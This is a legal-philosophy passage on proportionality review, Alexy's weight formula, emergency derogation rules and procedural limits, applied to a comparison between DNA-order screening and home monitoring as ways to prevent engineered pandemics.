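A law has to pass all four steps. The first requires a legitimate aim, such as protecting public health. Most laws pass it, because few governments admit to an illegitimate aim such as silencing their critics. Lawyers call the other three steps suitability, necessity and balancing.

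A Canadian drug law failed on suitability in 1986. It presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them, unless the accused could prove otherwise. The Supreme Court agreed that stopping drug dealers was an important aim, but found no rational connection between having a small quantity of a drug and dealing in it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has struck down measures at the later steps of the test. In 1980 it found a ban on puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for pure chocolate unnecessary, because a clear label would have protected shoppers just as well. In 1963 it rejected an order for doctors to take spinal fluid from a man facing a minor charge to find out whether he was mentally ill. The order failed at the balancing step because the procedure, though it might have supplied the evidence, was too severe for such a minor case.

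How well the necessity step protects liberty depends on how strictly judges read "equally effective". Suppose that checks on laboratories would stop 90 per cent of attackers, and that adding a camera in every home would stop 91 per cent. On a strict reading, the cameras pass the necessity step because no milder measure stops as many attackers. Judges could instead reject the cameras because the laboratory checks alone are nearly as effective, but they would then be weighing a small gain in safety against a large loss of liberty, which is the task of the last step.

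### Alexy's weight formula

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for this weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has tried to supply a standard. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, has judges grade an interference with a right as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). They grade the law's benefit on the same scale, according to how much harm would follow without the law. They then multiply each grade by the reliability of the evidence for it, which is 1 if the evidence is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false:

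weight of the right = (interference × reliability) ÷ (benefit × reliability)

The law fails if the result is above 1 and stands if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which Alexy leaves to the legislature's discretion.

German cases show how judges grade both an interference with liberty and the reasons for it. The Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings on cigarettes as a light interference with the tobacco companies' freedom, and the dangers of smoking as serious, so it found the warnings clearly justified. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference.

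The Court has also graded goods that nobody can measure. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army reservist a "born Murderer", and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference (4) with free expression. It thought "born Murderer" did moderate harm (2) at most, because the magazine had given many people similar joke titles. Dividing interference by harm gives at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the award could not stand for that insult. The Court thought "cripple" did serious harm (4), so the result was 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the magazine could be liable for that word.

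In a case about catastrophic risk, a law might interfere seriously and with certainty to prevent a danger that is equally serious but only plausible:

(4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 2

The law fails because people are certain to lose the liberty, while the evidence that they need to lose it is weaker. Other combinations give different results when the danger is serious and the interference certain:

| Interference | Reliable evidence of danger | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
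|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Alexy applies the same reasoning to Germany's ban on cannabis. The Constitutional Court upheld the ban although it found the legislature's evidence merely plausible. Under his formula, the Court must therefore have thought the interference was no more than moderate. Someone who thinks a criminal ban is a serious interference has to conclude either that the Court was wrong or that the evidence was stronger than the Court found.

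### Objections to the formula

The formula makes judges state their assumptions but does not supply them. Peixoto objects in *Robert Alexy's balancing* that judges still decide how much each right and benefit weighs. Alexy accepts that the formula works on judgments rather than measurements, but replies that judges can give reasons for those judgments and others can criticise them. This answers the charge that weighing is always arbitrary, though two careful judges may still disagree.

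*On Apples and Oranges* discusses another difficulty, which is whether the grades are quantities or only ranks. If "serious" means only "worse than moderate", there is no reason to count it as exactly twice as bad. With grades of 1, 2 and 3, a moderate interference weighed against a serious but plausible danger would give 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3, and the law would fail. With Alexy's grades, the result is a stalemate and the law stands. He prefers numbers that double because he thinks a right should count more and more heavily as the interference gets worse.

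The full formula also multiplies each side by the abstract weight of the right or principle at stake, meaning its importance independent of the case. Alexy omits these weights when they are equal, but he thinks the right to life outweighs a general freedom to act. If life has an abstract weight of 4 and the liberty at stake has a weight of 1, the result in the worked case falls from 2 to 1/2 and the law passes. An opponent of the law therefore has to argue that the liberty is nearly as important as life.

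Reliability is also different from probability. Scientists might have excellent evidence that a virus has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping from a laboratory. That evidence would score 1 for reliability, but the formula has no separate term for the low probability of escape. Judges would have to account for it by lowering the grade for the benefit, and Alexy does not say by how much.

For catastrophic risk, the most important feature of the scale is that it stops at 4. An attack that kills fifty people and one that kills everybody can both count as serious, so a minister cannot win every case by adding more future lives to the total. This protects liberty against the swamping objection without treating rights as absolute constraints. But it also means the two attacks can get the same score, even though the difference between them matters enormously. A government that would accept a curfew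 to save a city should presumably accept stricter limits to save humanity.

Alexy allows a finer scale of nine grades, running from 1 to 256, on which serious matters score 64, 128 or 256. Suppose extinction scores 256, halved to 128 because the evidence is only plausible, and the interference scores 64. The result is 64 ÷ 128 = 1/2, so the law now passes, although the simple scale would rate both sides "serious". The cap is most useful for dangers that are roughly alike. When they differ as much as a bombing and extinction do, judges need to say so and explain why the difference does or does not justify the particular limit.

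### Rules for emergencies

Human rights treaties let governments restrict rights further in an emergency, but only within limits. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which binds more than 170 states, a government may suspend some rights, which lawyers call derogation, during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It must proclaim the emergency officially and suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and it must tell the other states what it has suspended and why.

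The Covenant never allows states to suspend:

- the right not to be arbitrarily killed;
- the bans on torture, cruel treatment and medical experiments without consent;
- the bans on slavery and servitude;
- the ban on imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract;
- the ban on punishing acts that were legal when people did them;
- the right to recognition as a person before the law;
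- freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

This list omits privacy, free movement, assembly and freedom from detention. Most security measures restrict these liberties, so the list does little to settle disputes about surveillance or curfews. The United Nations committee that monitors the Covenant added in 2001 that detainees must always be able to ask a court whether their detention is lawful.

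In 1984 a group of legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to set out more precisely when states may limit or suspend rights. Their Siracusa Principles are not binding, but courts and campaigners often use them. A state must justify each limit and choose the least restrictive means that achieves its purpose. To suspend rights, it must face a threat that affects the whole population and endangers people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions. Economic difficulties alone do not justify a suspension.

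A British case shows how a court can apply such rules without judging the threat for itself. After September 2001, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The European Convention on Human Rights has a derogation rule much like Article 4. As Macdonald explains, only one of the nine judges who heard the case in 2004 denied that there was an emergency, although three others had doubts. Most of the judges nevertheless ruled against the government. They reasoned that if it did not need to detain British citizens who posed the same kind of threat, it did not need to detain foreigners. But a government can respond to a finding of unequal treatment by restricting more people. In 2005 Parliament replaced the detentions with control orders, which were milder but applied to citizens too.

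The Siracusa Principles fit catastrophic risk badly in one respect. They require an actual or imminent danger, and forbid measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Someone could release an engineered virus before any court had seen evidence that an attack was close. Yet dropping the requirement would let a state declare a permanent emergency, since there is always some potential danger. States would do better to prepare through ordinary laws, which may limit many rights without suspending them and must pass the proportionality test in normal times.

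### Procedural limits

Officials can misapply any of these tests, so many writers also want limits on how a power begins, operates and ends. Some American surveillance powers have ended through sunset clauses, which set a date when a power expires unless the legislature renews it. But legislators may renew a power out of habit, or let a useful one lapse during an unrelated dispute. A sunset clause also helps only if legislators know more when the power comes up for renewal than they did when they granted it.

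Independent review can supply some of the knowledge needed to judge whether a limit on liberty is justified. In Britain, a lawyer from outside government reviews terrorism legislation. The reviewer can read secret material, and the government publishes the reviewer's reports, but ministers may ignore the advice. A judge can refuse a warrant, but usually hears only the government's side. Using both reduces these weaknesses, though neither can detect everything an agency conceals.

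Compensation makes the public bear some of the cost of its own protection, which is fairer than leaving it all to the few people whose liberty is limited. Germany replaces much of the income that people lose when officials quarantine them, which also gives infected people less reason to hide. However, a scheme that replaces lost wages costs the state little when it confines the poor, and it is unclear how much money would make up for a year of wrongful suspicion.

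The most ambitious proposal, in Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), is to require increasingly large majorities in Congress to prolong an emergency. After a major attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for a week or so. A simple majority could then extend them for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. After about half a year, just over a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension. South Africa's constitution uses a milder version, requiring a majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60 per cent for later ones.

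Ackerman wanted the rising majorities because the emergency power he proposed was severe. Under his proposal, the government could hold people for about six weeks on weaker evidence than the ordinary law requires, partly to reassure a frightened public, and would compensate them afterwards. He feared that without a separate emergency system, each attack would permanently weaken the ordinary law.

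David Cole replied in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that it is wrong to lock people up without grounds for suspecting them individually, even if a large majority is in favour and it reassures other people. He also doubted that the rising majorities would protect the people most likely to suffer, since detainees tend to belong to minorities with few votes. Ackerman's rule tests only how many legislators support a measure, regardless of its effect on people.

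The votes on the USA PATRIOT Act give some support to arguments both for and against requiring a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed. In October 2001 the Act passed the House of Representatives by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, so even an 80 per cent rule would not have stopped it. In December 2005 only 59 per cent of the House (251 to 174) supported a renewal. A rising threshold could therefore have ended powers granted out of fear, but it would not have helped people whom the government detained in the first weeks of the emergency.

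The rule is also less suitable for a lasting danger. If cheap engineered viruses became possible, they would remain possible, and a fifth of the legislature could remove the protection against them. Requiring rising majorities makes more sense for detention or curfews after an attack than for a permanent licensing law.

### The rules on ordering DNA

Two ways of preventing an engineered pandemic show how the tests work together. A state could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or it could monitor every home for signs that someone is making a virus.

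Companies that sell DNA already compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences, and if they find a match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The American government first recommended this screening in 2010 and later made it a condition of research funding, but a presidential order in 2025 left those rules in doubt, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

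The White House issued new DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026, and they will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and the benchtop machines that make them. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Each new machine must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

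The rules cover private laboratories, companies and individuals only if they take federal money. The biologist Kevin Esvelt also worries that attackers could get around the minimum length, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a summary of *Science*'s reporting by 王 (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that the rules do not cover machines already in use, and that people can alter viruses without ordering DNA.

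Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers. Suppliers have a commercial reason to support this. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from those that screen, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, who heads a DNA company. But one country's rules leave suppliers elsewhere free to sell, and China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could still spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want to sell in the United States.

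### Screening orders or watching every home

Screening and home monitoring have the same legitimate aim, and both would probably prevent some attacks. Screening has gaps, and so would home monitoring, since an attacker could work in a university or a rented warehouse. But a law can be suitable without being perfect, so the first two steps of the proportionality test do little to distinguish between the two measures.

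The necessity step rules out more, because it forbids a limit on liberty when a milder one would work. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening of DNA orders. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories called it one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available. They are not neutral, since the cost falls mainly on DNA companies rather than on AI developers. But it is hard to think of a milder rule that would stop a supplier from unknowingly sending dangerous DNA to an attacker. A government could not defend cameras in every home as necessary while it still let private buyers order DNA without screening. It would first have to require screening, and then show that a serious danger remained.

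Under Alexy's formula, screening is a light interference (1) for most customers. If the danger is serious (4) and the evidence plausible (1/2), the result is 1 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1/2, so screening passes. Even if refusing an amateur biologist's order counts as a moderate interference (2), the result is 1 and the legislature may decide. Monitoring every home is a serious interference (4), so with the same danger and evidence the result is 2 and the measure fails.

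German law exempts some conversations in the home from balancing. In 2004 the Constitutional Court ruled that police who bug a home must stop listening when a conversation belongs to the core of private life, such as an intimate talk between husband and wife, and that no public interest could justify recording it. Talk of planned crimes is not protected, but a system that looks for plots in every home has to listen to intimate conversations to find the criminal ones.

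Monitoring every home would also be much harder than screening to reconcile with the emergency rules, because it would almost certainly require a state to suspend rights, which screening does not. A government could not meet the Siracusa standard by arguing that someone might one day make a virus.

A legislature can also check whether screening works without waiting for a disaster. Under the new American rules, government testers will send suspicious orders to DNA suppliers to see whether they catch them. Home monitoring could be tested too, but people would have to stage attack preparations in a sample of homes, and the test would not show whether officials were misusing the recordings. Compensation could help DNA companies with the cost of screening. Compensating people would mean little if the state watched everyone, because the people receiving the money would also be the taxpayers providing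 it.

Reasonable people can still disagree about screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want most suppliers to screen by 2030 while legitimate customers keep cheap and easy access. They also want enough secrecy that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy would make screening safer, but the public would find it harder to learn how many dangerous orders get through or how often suppliers turn away honest customers. Eight years of records on who ordered which DNA could interest companies' rivals and police investigating unrelated crimes, so the law needs to specify who may read them.

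People would disagree more strongly if the danger grew. Suppose reliable evidence showed that one person could make a deadly virus at home, using equipment and materials no rule could control. The evidence for home monitoring would then score 1 rather than 1/2, giving a stalemate under the simple formula, and the finer scale might favour monitoring. Someone who gives great weight to the survival of humanity could accept monitoring as a last resort. Someone who thinks the core of private life should never be weighed against other interests, or who expects the state to use the cameras against its opponents, could still refuse.
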